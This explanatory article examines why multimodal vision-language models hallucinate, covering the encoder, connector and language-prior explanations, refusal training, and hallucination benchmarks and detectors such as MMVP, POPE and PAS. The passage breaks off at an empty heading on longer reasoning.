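# Why multimodal language models hallucinate, and what refusal training changes

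## How multimodal models are built and what counts as a hallucination

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes pictures and text and returns text. People use it to caption photographs, read scanned forms and answer questions about charts or X-rays. These models often answer a question even when the picture does not contain the answer, when they cannot make out the relevant detail, or when they lack the fact that links the picture to the question. The resulting answer, which researchers call a hallucination, is usually fluent and confident.

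One response to hallucination is to train models to refuse when they lack the evidence or knowledge to answer. "Refusal" here does not include declining to help with something dangerous. Refusals reduce the number of false statements, but it is less clear whether the training changes what causes the false statements or only hides some of them. Answering that requires knowing how the models work and what exactly counts as an error.

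Suppose someone gives a vision-language model a photograph of a small brown wading bird of a rare species, standing on a mudflat with a metal ring on one leg. The ring has tiny letters that a person can read by enlarging the image. The user asks what species the bird is, what letters are on the ring, and what was behind the photographer.

### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), a connector that converts those vectors into a form the language model can read, and the language model itself. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions for a small model of this kind from the company Zyphra.

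The software first resizes the photograph so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. If the resized image is 1,120 by 840 pixels, the encoder divides it into 4,800 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connector then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the same length as those that represent words. This produces 1,200 vectors, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The ring on the bird's leg may fall inside a single one, which has to represent the letters along with the metal, the leg and some mud. The vector is long and can preserve the letters, but this is not guaranteed.

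The 1,200 vectors now enter the language model's context. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them, the language model treats each one like the vector of any other token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The question follows, and the model produces its answer one token at a time:

P(y | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) × …

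Here v stands for the image vectors, x for the question and y for the answer. The image appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't require the answer to depend on it. If the words "which species is this wading bird" already make "dunlin" (a common wader) a likely continuation, the model can write "dunlin" with little help from the picture. A model's language prior is the probability it gives each answer based on the text alone. The formula also has no separate step that checks whether the input is enough to answer the question. The model generates "I cannot tell from this photograph" the same way it generates "dunlin", according to the probability of the tokens.

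Some designs depart from this outline. The Qwen3-VL models also feed vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a wider shift towards training on images from the beginning, instead of joining an encoder to a finished language model. The older approach remains useful, though. In experiments reported in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), which added vision to a language model trained only on text, the version without an encoder did worse on visual question answering. The open models that academics use in many hallucination experiments (LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL) mostly have the three parts.

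### The stages of training

Shapourian and colleagues list four stages, the first of which is encoder pretraining. A common method, which OpenAI introduced with its model CLIP, uses a large collection of captioned images to train the encoder to give each picture a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

Caption alignment comes next and mainly concerns the connector. Qwen3-VL's developers trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-reading material, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion further tokens. A model gets much of its chance to learn about birds during this joint training. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a sampling scheme that shows the model prominent entities more often than obscure ones, so a rare wader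 would get few examples.

The third stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to respond to requests through supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. The developer supplies a photograph, a question and an example response, and the training makes each token of that response more probable. The procedure is the same whether the response is a species name or "The photograph does not show what was behind the camera".

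The last stage, which Zyphra left for later work, is preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation takes two responses to the same input, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. For the question about what stood behind the photographer, the chosen response might be a refusal and the rejected one "a car park". The best-known method, DPO, measures the change in relative probability against a frozen copy of the model from before this training, while another method, ORPO, doesn't use a copy. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

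All of these methods adjust the probability of text. A preference pair marks the refusal as better than "a car park" but does not include the reason. The model may learn the intended reason, that the camera pointed the other way, or a cruder rule, such as refusing questions that contain the word "behind".

### False of the image, false of the world

A hallucination is something a model states as true that its input does not support or that is false of the world. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls a conflict with the image a failure of faithfulness and a conflict with established knowledge a failure of factuality. For example, saying that the bird is standing on a rock when the photograph shows it on mud is a failure of faithfulness, while saying that dunlins nest in trees is a failure of factuality, whatever the photograph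 shows.

Misnaming a species is harder to classify, though the label matters less than finding the cause of the error. For Chen and colleagues, describing apples as peaches is a failure of faithfulness, but mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids is a failure of factuality. The difference seems to be how much knowledge is needed to name the object. Under their scheme, calling the rare wader a dunlin is probably a failure of factuality, though it could also be said to contradict the photograph.

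People disagree more seriously about claims that nobody can check against the input. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the word has no fixed meaning until one specifies a reference: what is true, which part of it the model can observe, and which source takes precedence if two conflict. On their definition, a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false by that reference. A claim whose truth is unknown does not automatically count. Suppose the model answers "a car park" to the question about what stood behind the photographer. The truth of that claim is unknown if the reference is the photograph, but if the reference is the real scene, the claim is either false or true by luck.

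The broader definition above counts "a car park" as a hallucination whether or not it is correct, because nothing in the photograph supports it. This definition is more useful for studying refusal, since a test that checked only whether the statement was true would give the model credit for a lucky guess.

### The two boundaries

*Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two boundaries for deciding when a multimodal model should refuse. The extrinsic boundary separates what the input contains from what it does not. A photograph does not show what stood behind the photographer, for example, and no improvement to the model would change that. (If the image never arrived and the model answers as if it had, the answer is a mirage.) The intrinsic boundary separates what the model can perceive and knows from what it cannot perceive or does not know. The photograph contains the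 letters on the ring and everything a good ornithologist would need to name the bird, but reading the letters and naming the bird may both be outside a given model's intrinsic boundary.

These terms are easy to confuse with an older pair from research on text summaries. In that research, according to Liu and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be verified from the source. The older terms classify statements, while Wang and colleagues' boundaries concern what information is available and where.

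Wang and colleagues treat failures of perception and failures of knowledge as one type, since a refusal is the right response to both. An inquiry into causes has to separate them because the remedies differ. An enlarged crop of the ring might let the model read the letters, but it would not help the model identify the species if it had never learned the name. A page from a field guide could help with that, though not with reading the ring. Supplying one missing thing at a time and seeing which answer changes is therefore a rough way to diagnose the failure.

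The boundaries are less sharp than the definitions suggest. The lettering is a matter of perception only because the letters are legible in the image file. If the camera had blurred them, the question would lie beyond the extrinsic boundary. The intrinsic boundary varies between models and has a wide grey area. For example, if a model names the bird correctly four times in ten, the question falls on neither side. Wang and colleagues estimate this boundary by sampling several answers to a question and counting how many are correct. They then train the model to refuse questions where that share is low.

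The boundaries also don't account for every wrong answer. A model can register the bird's features, have learned its name in training, and still write "dunlin" because the language prior favours the more common bird. That error lies inside both boundaries, so declining the question would be a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a question the model could have answered correctly.

### Telling a cause from a suppressed answer

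Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse, and it then declines all three questions about the bird. Each refusal looks defensible, but a model that had only learned to decline questions about birds would produce the same output. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, point out more generally that a refusal does not show that the model recognised the lack of evidence. They separate refusals that cite missing evidence from those that cite safety and those that give no clear reason. This helps, although training can also teach a model to give a reason by rote.

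Either of two results would show that the training acts on a cause. The first is that wrong answers become right, so the model that wrote "dunlin" now names the rare species in photographs outside its training set. The second is that, in new cases, whether the model answers starts to depend on the available evidence. It declines to read a blurred ring but reads the letters when another photograph shows them large. It declines to say what stood behind the photographer until someone supplies a second picture that faces the other way. For the species question, the evidence includes the model's own knowledge, so the model should still name a bird it knows, such as a robin. If refusals rise and neither result appears, the training has only suppressed output.

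Suppression can still be useful. Wang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. On that scale, a model that refuses everything averages 0, while one that answers everything and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2. For a task like identifying edible mushrooms, the model that always refuses is the better choice. But a higher score doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong, because replacing any wrong answer with a refusal gains a point.

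Paired questions are a better test. MM-UPD, a benchmark that *Dr. No* (2026) describes, matches each solvable question with an unsolvable variant and reports "dual accuracy", which credits a model only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the other. A model that always refuses or always answers scores zero. But in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier to predict whether an MM-UPD item was answerable, using the question and answer options but not the image, and it was right about 90% of the time. A model could therefore do well by learning how unanswerable questions tend to look. On a set of questions that He and Chen filtered to remove such cues, the same kind of classifier was right about 48% of the time, roughly chance.

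The stricter remedy is to keep the question fixed and change only the picture. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, did this with medical scans that show a lesion. In one copy of each scan, software painted over the lesion. In the control copy it painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The measure is the difference in how often a model says that the lesion is absent or refers the case to a clinician:

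evidence sensitivity gap = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | other patch erased)

A model that gives one of those two responses in 90% of cases, whatever the scan shows, gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Nine leading commercial models had gaps between 0.269 and 0.470 and still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased lesions. A small model that Gurram trained on edited scans reached 0.758, so training can make answers follow the evidence more closely. Gurram also tried twelve more variants of the training or the surrounding system, including preference optimisation, along with 270 rules for deciding when to answer. Every apparent gain came from a shifted threshold that made the model say "absent" or "refer" more readily, not from better discrimination between the two kinds of scan.

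The failure of the decision rules has a mathematical explanation. A rule that only decides when to abstain relies on signals the model already produces, so its gap between the two conditions cannot exceed the total variation distance between those signals (a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far two probability distributions differ). Training that changes the signals is not bound by this limit, so the failure of the training variants is an empirical finding rather than a mathematical necessity. That finding comes from one single-author preprint on closed medical questions. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which scans the software had altered, still called the lesion present on 54.7% of reads of erased images, so some of the models' "false" reports may concern signs that the erasure left behind.

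The requirement that refusals extend to new cases is just as demanding, and the clearest warnings come from text-only models. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which included an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The refusals depended on that instruction, and accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero when the test prompts left it out. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares two kinds of hallucination. After training on wrong answers unconnected to anything it had learned about the subject, a Llama model refused 82% of new cases of that kind. Similar training on wrong answers that grew out of real associations with the subject produced refusals in only 33% of new cases. Answering "dunlin" for a bird that closely resembles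 one looks more like the second kind.

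## Visual detail that is lost or never used

A simple explanation for many hallucinations is that the model misses visual detail. If the letters on the wader's ring never reach the language model, it can only guess at them, and changing how it writes cannot recover them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VCGD* that correcting a model's output cannot cure hallucinations when the model fails to identify what is in the image. They therefore had a second model describe the image in words and combined next-word predictions based on that description with those based on the image. Scores on several hallucination benchmarks improved.

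That result fits the eyesight explanation, but it would also fit a model whose image vectors contained the detail but whose language model could not use it. A written description avoids both problems. The remedy for lost detail is a sharper image, a better encoder or a better connector, while unused detail calls for more training of the language model.

### What caption matching leaves out

The case against the encoder starts with CLIP's training, which pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from the others. For a batch of pictures and their captions, the loss for picture i is:

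lossᵢ = −log [ exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the picture's vector, tᵢ is the vector of its own caption, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ is a scaling constant.

Suppose two photographs, one of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right, both have the caption "a dog on a lawn". The photographs affect the loss only through their similarity to captions, and neither caption mentions direction, so giving them different vectors does not lower the loss. A caption that did say "facing left" would help only a little, because "dog" and "lawn" would be enough to identify the correct caption unless the batch also contained a right-facing dog on a lawn. The two vectors may still differ, but training does little to separate them.

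In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They collected pairs of pictures whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For 150 pairs, they found the visible difference and wrote simple questions about it, such as which way a dog is facing. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Random guessing would score 25%.

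People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would mean about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent. Of the models that Tong and colleagues tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points below people. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures always fails the pair, so we would expect a model that doesn't detect the difference at all to score below chance.

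Larger encoders did not solve the problem. Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested how well ten CLIP-type encoders matched pairs of pictures with short descriptions. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of pairs. An encoder with almost twelve times as many parameters matched 33.3%, and the best of the ten matched 39.3%. Higher image resolution made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models with CLIP-type encoders, tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP. The correlations were above 0.7, but each was calculated from only nine data points.

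MMVP doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary photographs, because its pairs were chosen for being ones that CLIP confuses. The similarity score also compares single vectors that each summarise a whole picture, whereas LLaVA passes hundreds of vectors to its language model, one for each patch. Two pictures can have nearly the same summary vector and still differ in the patches that show the dog's head.

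### What the connector discards

Detail that survives the encoder still has to pass through the connector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, checked whether pictures keep the same neighbours when it converts their vectors. For each picture x, they found the k most similar pictures before and after the connector and computed the share that appeared in both lists:

R(x, k) = |neighbours before ∩ neighbours after| / k

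The ratio is the share of a picture's nearest neighbours that stay the same, so two out of three gives 67%. The average for LLaVA was at most 61.6%. About half of the neighbours stayed the same in Idefics2, another open model, and only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL.

A connector can change which images are nearest neighbours and still improve retrieval. Li and colleagues also tested retrieval on photographs of 200 bird species, checking how often the five nearest pictures included a correct match. The connector lowered this rate from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. (The paper's text gives a 41.4% fall for LLaVA, which does not match its own table.) For Qwen2.5-VL, the model whose neighbours changed most, the rate rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. Because a connector works only from the encoder's output and cannot add facts about the picture, the information that improved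 retrieval must already have been in Qwen's encoder vectors, in a form that simply comparing distances did not pick up.

Li and colleagues trained a second network to run the connector in reverse and measured how far each reconstructed patch vector was from the original, which let them look for losses in particular parts of an image. They applied this to photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer to a question. LLaVA was less accurate when that region was reconstructed poorly. In one photograph, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a row and answered "18" instead of "8". Patches showing the 8 were among the ten reconstructed worst. For Idefics2, poor reconstruction anywhere in the image went with lower accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

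These correlations are suggestive, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a large reconstruction error may come from the reconstruction network itself. In their tests on LLaVA's vectors, a simple network had an average error of about 0.05, while a larger network of a different type had an error of about 0.23 on the same task. LLaVA's connector also puts out four times as many numbers as it takes in, so its output size doesn't force it to discard anything. The case for loss is stronger with Idefics2, whose connector reduces 576 vectors to 64.

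### Reading out the answer after each stage

A more direct way to find the fault is to check, stage by stage, whether the correct answer is still recoverable. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did this for several open models. For bird species, the procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, run labelled photographs through it, and save the vectors that leave the encoder, averaged into one vector per photograph.
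2. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to predict the species from that average. Test it on photographs it has not seen.
3. Do the same with the vectors that leave the connector, and again with those at the end of the language model.
4. Ask the model the question in words and compare its answer with the probes.

The fault probably lies in the stage where accuracy drops. Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, since a probe that did well on those would be memorising its training examples. For the version of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

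| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after connector | Probe at end of language model | Written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Guessing would score 6.6% on the species and breeds and 25% on the other two tasks. For birds and dogs, accuracy falls by a few points in the connector and by more than 50 in the language model. A bigger language model recovers some of the loss. With LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family, going from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers about dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the accuracy of the probe after the connector stayed at about 87%.

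In the last row, the full model does better than the probe. The language model scored only 25.6% on this task without the picture, so the image vectors must contain enough spatial information to support 63% accuracy, or 74% in the larger version of LLaVA-1.5. The probe probably missed this information because averaging the patch vectors blurs the position of each object. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about spatial arrangement, but their numbers don't support this. Unlike a successful probe, a failed one doesn't show whether the information is present.

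The bird and dog results also need some caution, because they may reflect a gap in knowledge more than a failure to use visible detail. The probe learns species names from labelled photographs, while the language model must already have connected those names with how the animals look. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, so the model may have lacked that connection.

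Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks that need no names. In one, the model is given two pictures of the same scene and has to choose which of four lettered dots in the second matches a dot in the first. Fu and colleagues compared the encoder's vector for the first dot with its vectors for the four candidates and took the most similar, which needs no training. With CLIP as the encoder, this method was right 53.2% of the time, but a vision-language model built on the same encoder was right 18.1% of the time. That model scored 24.5% when given a blank image instead. With DINOv2, accuracy fell from 81.9% for the encoder alone to 17.0% for the vision-language model.

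The encoder was identical in both conditions, so it could not account for the gap. Fu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on vectors from inside the connector and the language model. These generally worked as well as before, but some results dropped sharply in the final layer. They suspect that this layer produces words at the expense of visual features. They then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples of each task and the same number of adjustable parameters. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. Adding learned vectors to the prompt made little difference, so awkward wording was probably not the main problem.

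The direct method has an unfair advantage, because the researchers' code already specifies where the dots are and what to compare. The language model has to find the dots, read their letters and work out how to compare them, so part of the gap exists because it never learned that procedure. The main models in the study had another disadvantage, because only their connectors were trained on images while the language models stayed frozen. But Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts to work together.

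### Whether a better encoder would help

If the encoder were the main bottleneck, replacing it should produce large gains. Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in LLaVA. The best mixture raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving the two sets of vectors avoided that drop and brought MMVP to 16.7%. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150. Guessing would score 25%, so only the 28.0% result is above chance, and only slightly.

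Fu and colleagues' comparison also supports this. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of their six tasks when they read its vectors directly, but it did not produce the best vision-language model on any of the six. They conclude that adding encoders is unlikely to fix the underlying failure, though they accept that current encoders have weaknesses, for example with three-dimensional shape. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three CLIP-based models and likewise found that CLIP's vectors contain information the language model can readily use, despite CLIP's known limitations.

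Two interventions that don't change the model's weights also suggest that some errors are not due to missing detail. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often attend to the relevant part of an image even when they answer wrongly. Highlighting that part raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models missed hidden content in full-size pictures but recognised it after the researchers shrank the images. Shrinking removes detail, so a lack of detail cannot explain the original failure. The encoder could still be at fault, because it produces different vectors for a smaller image.

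Besides being lost or unused, a visual detail can reach the language model and get mixed up with something else there. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* identifies directions inside Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models that correspond to visual concepts. Changing the activations along these directions could make a model treat a red flower as blue, so the directions affect its answers. The more two concepts' directions overlapped, the more often models made certain errors.

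Little of this evidence covers the leading commercial models. Reading out each stage requires access to a model's activations, which is why Chandhok and colleagues could not include GPT-4V or Gemini. With closed models, outsiders can only change the picture and see whether the answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this test to classic visual illusions and reports that many models keep their answer after an edit has made it wrong. It lists low resolution, tangled image vectors and reliance on the language prior among the likely causes, but testing answers alone cannot show which of them is responsible.

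So replacing the encoder is a poor general remedy on present evidence, at least without training the language model to use the new vectors. It may still help with a detail as small as the letters on the ring, if a probe cannot recover them from the original encoder's vectors.

### Captions finer than the model's perception

Training can turn weak perception into confident false statements. Suppose a training caption mentions "three limousines" in a car park, and the model can detect the vehicles but not count them. Supervised fine-tuning still raises the probability of "three". Since the model cannot get the number from the image, it can best reduce its loss by learning which numbers usually appear in similar captions. It learns to supply a plausible count and gets no example of leaving the count out.

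The length of captions may have a similar effect. A model ends its response by producing a special token, and training it to imitate a long caption teaches it to delay that token until the caption ends. If it has already described everything it can perceive, it learns to keep writing anyway. Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Less is More* that even after this training, models compare the text so far with the image in determining whether to stop. The paper proposes a training objective that makes better use of this ability and a filter that removes training examples likely to interfere with it.

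Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the idea by fitting the captions to the model. Their method, KnowAda, uses a language model to write questions that each caption answers. The vision-language model then answers each question several times from the picture alone, much as in Wang and colleagues' estimate of the intrinsic boundary. In the main experiments, a question counted as unknown if more than 20% of the answers were wrong. Google's Gemini model then rewrote the caption to remove or generalise the unknown details, so that "three limousines" became "vehicles". Human-written captions shrank from an average of 122 words to about 81.

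Human judges found that 17.1% of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's statements contradicted the picture after training on the adapted captions, compared with 33.4% after training on the original captions. But its descriptions were also half as long, and the share of the reference description that they covered fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. For PaliGemma, another model, contradictions fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%. The judges saw only 20 images per model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The LLaVA model left out many of the details it would have got wrong, along with some it would have got right, and these results give no evidence that it perceived more than before.

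Yanuka and colleagues also ran a control that removed details at random. By their automatic measure, contradictions fell from 47.2% with the original captions to 34.7% with random removal and 33.7% with KnowAda. They take the difference as evidence that unknown details are harmful, but random removal alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Random removal would also have removed many unknown details, since roughly half of the questions about a typical caption counted as unknown, so the control doesn't cleanly isolate their effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that less detailed captions reduce false statements in this model, but only weak evidence that the harm comes specifically from details the model cannot perceive.

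## Expectations from text that override the image

A model that cannot count the vehicles in an image may write "three limousines" because three is a likely number. According to the language-prior explanation of hallucination, expectations from text can determine the answer even when the image vectors contain the correct one.

### What the words alone predict

One way to measure the prior is to compare two predictions for the next word w, one with the picture and one without it:

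contribution of the image = log P(w | image, text so far) − log P(w | text so far)

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a desk and has written "a monitor, a keyboard and a". If "mouse" has a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.55 without it, the photograph's contribution is about 0.09. If "cactus" has a probability of 0.20 with the photograph and 0.001 without it, the contribution is about 5.3. The model would probably have written "mouse" whatever the photograph showed, but "cactus" almost certainly came from the photograph. "Mouse" is still usually correct, because most desks with a keyboard also have a mouse. The prior produces a hallucination only when the desk in the photograph has no mouse.

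The second probability is hard to obtain, because a vision-language model normally has an image in its context when it makes predictions. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) estimated it by keeping the text fixed and averaging the model's predictions over a set of other photographs, then used the difference to detect hallucinated objects in image descriptions. Words that the real photograph did little to support were more likely to be false. The best version of the method had a detection score of 82.2%, averaged over three models and two sets of photographs. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated word is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50%.

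Researchers often trace these expectations to objects that tend to appear together, such as a keyboard and a mouse. POPE, a benchmark that Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for this with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, by how common they are in the whole dataset, or, in the "adversarial" set, by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture.

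Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, report results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Because half of the correct answers are "yes", their figures also give the rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects:

false "yes" rate = share of "yes" answers + 0.5 − accuracy

The rate was 2.1% for random objects, 4.6% for common ones and 9.0% for the adversarial set, which is the order the co-occurrence explanation predicts. But the model answered "no" for about 24% of the objects that were present, so most of its errors on POPE were omissions.

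### Familiar things with one detail changed

POPE can't easily separate a strong prior from weak perception, because a model that perceives the image poorly also has to guess. A sharper test changes one visible detail of something every model has learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of five-legged mammals, three-legged birds, a four-striped version of the Adidas logo and chessboards with a piece missing, then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

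Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy over seven categories was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. The models did little better when Vo and colleagues told them to rely only on the image or to check their answers.

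Poor visual perception doesn't explain this pattern well. A model that could not count legs would make varied mistakes, but these errors clustered on one number. Image resolution made little difference. A probe on encoder vectors also got leg counts right 95.26% of the time, though the encoders must have come from open-weight models, not Gemini or o3.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background from the altered pictures, for example by cutting the logo out of the shoe around it. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. They conclude that the background prompts the model to give the answer it already associates with the subject. The share of familiar answers fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so the models must have replaced many familiar answers with other wrong ones. They also seem to be weak at counting, which their reliance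 on familiar answers had hidden. With the backgrounds in place, models trained specifically to count did better than the others, at 36.02% accuracy, but were still wrong most of the time.

"Language prior" is also an imperfect name for what happens here. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't identify the animal, so the model has to use the picture to answer "two" for a chicken and "four" for a puma. It recognises the animal and then gives its usual number of legs without counting. Comparing predictions with and without the image would show that the image contributes a lot, even though the answer is wrong.

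A model's expectations can come from the rest of the picture, as well as from text or the identity of the subject. One category used new grids of dots or tally marks in which a single cell broke the pattern, so the expectation did not come from general knowledge. Accuracy was 22.44%, and 43.45% of answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so some of the questions are hard for them too. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, showed similar failures. Both models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

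### Attention to the image

If the prior takes over while a model is writing, there might be a trace of this in the model's attention. Attention is the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens to compute the vector for the current one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a vision-language model, they divide into four parts:

weight on the opening marker + weight on the image + weight on the instruction + weight on the words already written = 1

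As a description gets longer, the model's attention is divided among more written words, and the share on the image tends to fall. Hallucinated objects also tend to appear late in a description. Together, these patterns suggest that models gradually stop using the image and continue from their own text.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues built a detector on this idea at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their Prelim Attention Score, or PAS, is the weight that an object word places on the words already written. Its average detection score was 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for an earlier measure based on the weight on the image. They suggest that when PAS is high, the model is in an "alternative operating mode" and relies on its own text. The laboratory presented PAS at a computer vision conference in June 2026. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) lists medical imaging and engineering diagrams among the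 possible uses of PAS.

A simpler explanation is that PAS mainly measures how late a word comes in the description. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hallucinations using only a word's position. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, position scored 83.2% and PAS scored 83.4%.

They then tested the effect of position separately from that of content. For objects mentioned late in a description, they deleted all the preceding sentences, which moved the word closer to the start, and PAS fell. When they instead replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the word in roughly the same place, PAS changed very little. They estimated that position accounted for about 98% of the fall. Replacing the photograph with a blank grey image, while keeping the original description, also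 barely affected how well PAS detected hallucinations. When they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared earlier and PAS detected them at a rate near chance.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' results give a similar reason for caution. In the first layer, which PAS uses by default, low weight on the opening marker detected hallucinations with an average score of 83.5%, compared with 84.8% for PAS on the same photographs. The marker comes before the image and carries no information about it. In that layer, each word's representation does not yet include information from the image or the other words, so it is an odd place to look for a change in how the model operates.

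A word's position in the description can even reverse the comparison between correct and hallucinated words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention weight on the image is 0.40 for correct words and 0.42 for hallucinated ones early in a description, and 0.20 and 0.22 late in it. The weight is higher for hallucinated words at both points. But if 90% of correct words come early and 90% of hallucinated words come late, the overall averages are 0.38 for correct words and 0.24 for hallucinated ones. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in real attention data.

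Attention may still help detect hallucinations. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the attention weight on the image had a detection score of 79.3%, compared with 73.9% for position. Where the weight falls may matter too. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is spread across the image for hallucinated words but concentrated on particular regions for correct ones.

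These detection results can't show that low attention causes hallucinations. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues call low attention to the image a "symptom" and treat reliance on earlier words as the more direct signal. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the attention while keeping the text and the word's position fixed, then check whether the model replaced false words with true ones. *Seeing but Not Believing* showed that even attention to the right region of the image doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

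Chen, Yang and colleagues used their grey image to check individual words more directly. They replaced the photograph with the grey image, gave the model its own description up to a hallucinated object, and checked which word it predicted next. If the model still predicted the same object, the text was enough to produce it. If the prediction changed, the photograph had contributed to the error, perhaps through a misleading visual feature. Both results occurred, so the prior cannot explain every hallucination. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the photograph may have had an indirect influence, because the model had generated the earlier words from the real photograph.

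### Longer reasoning

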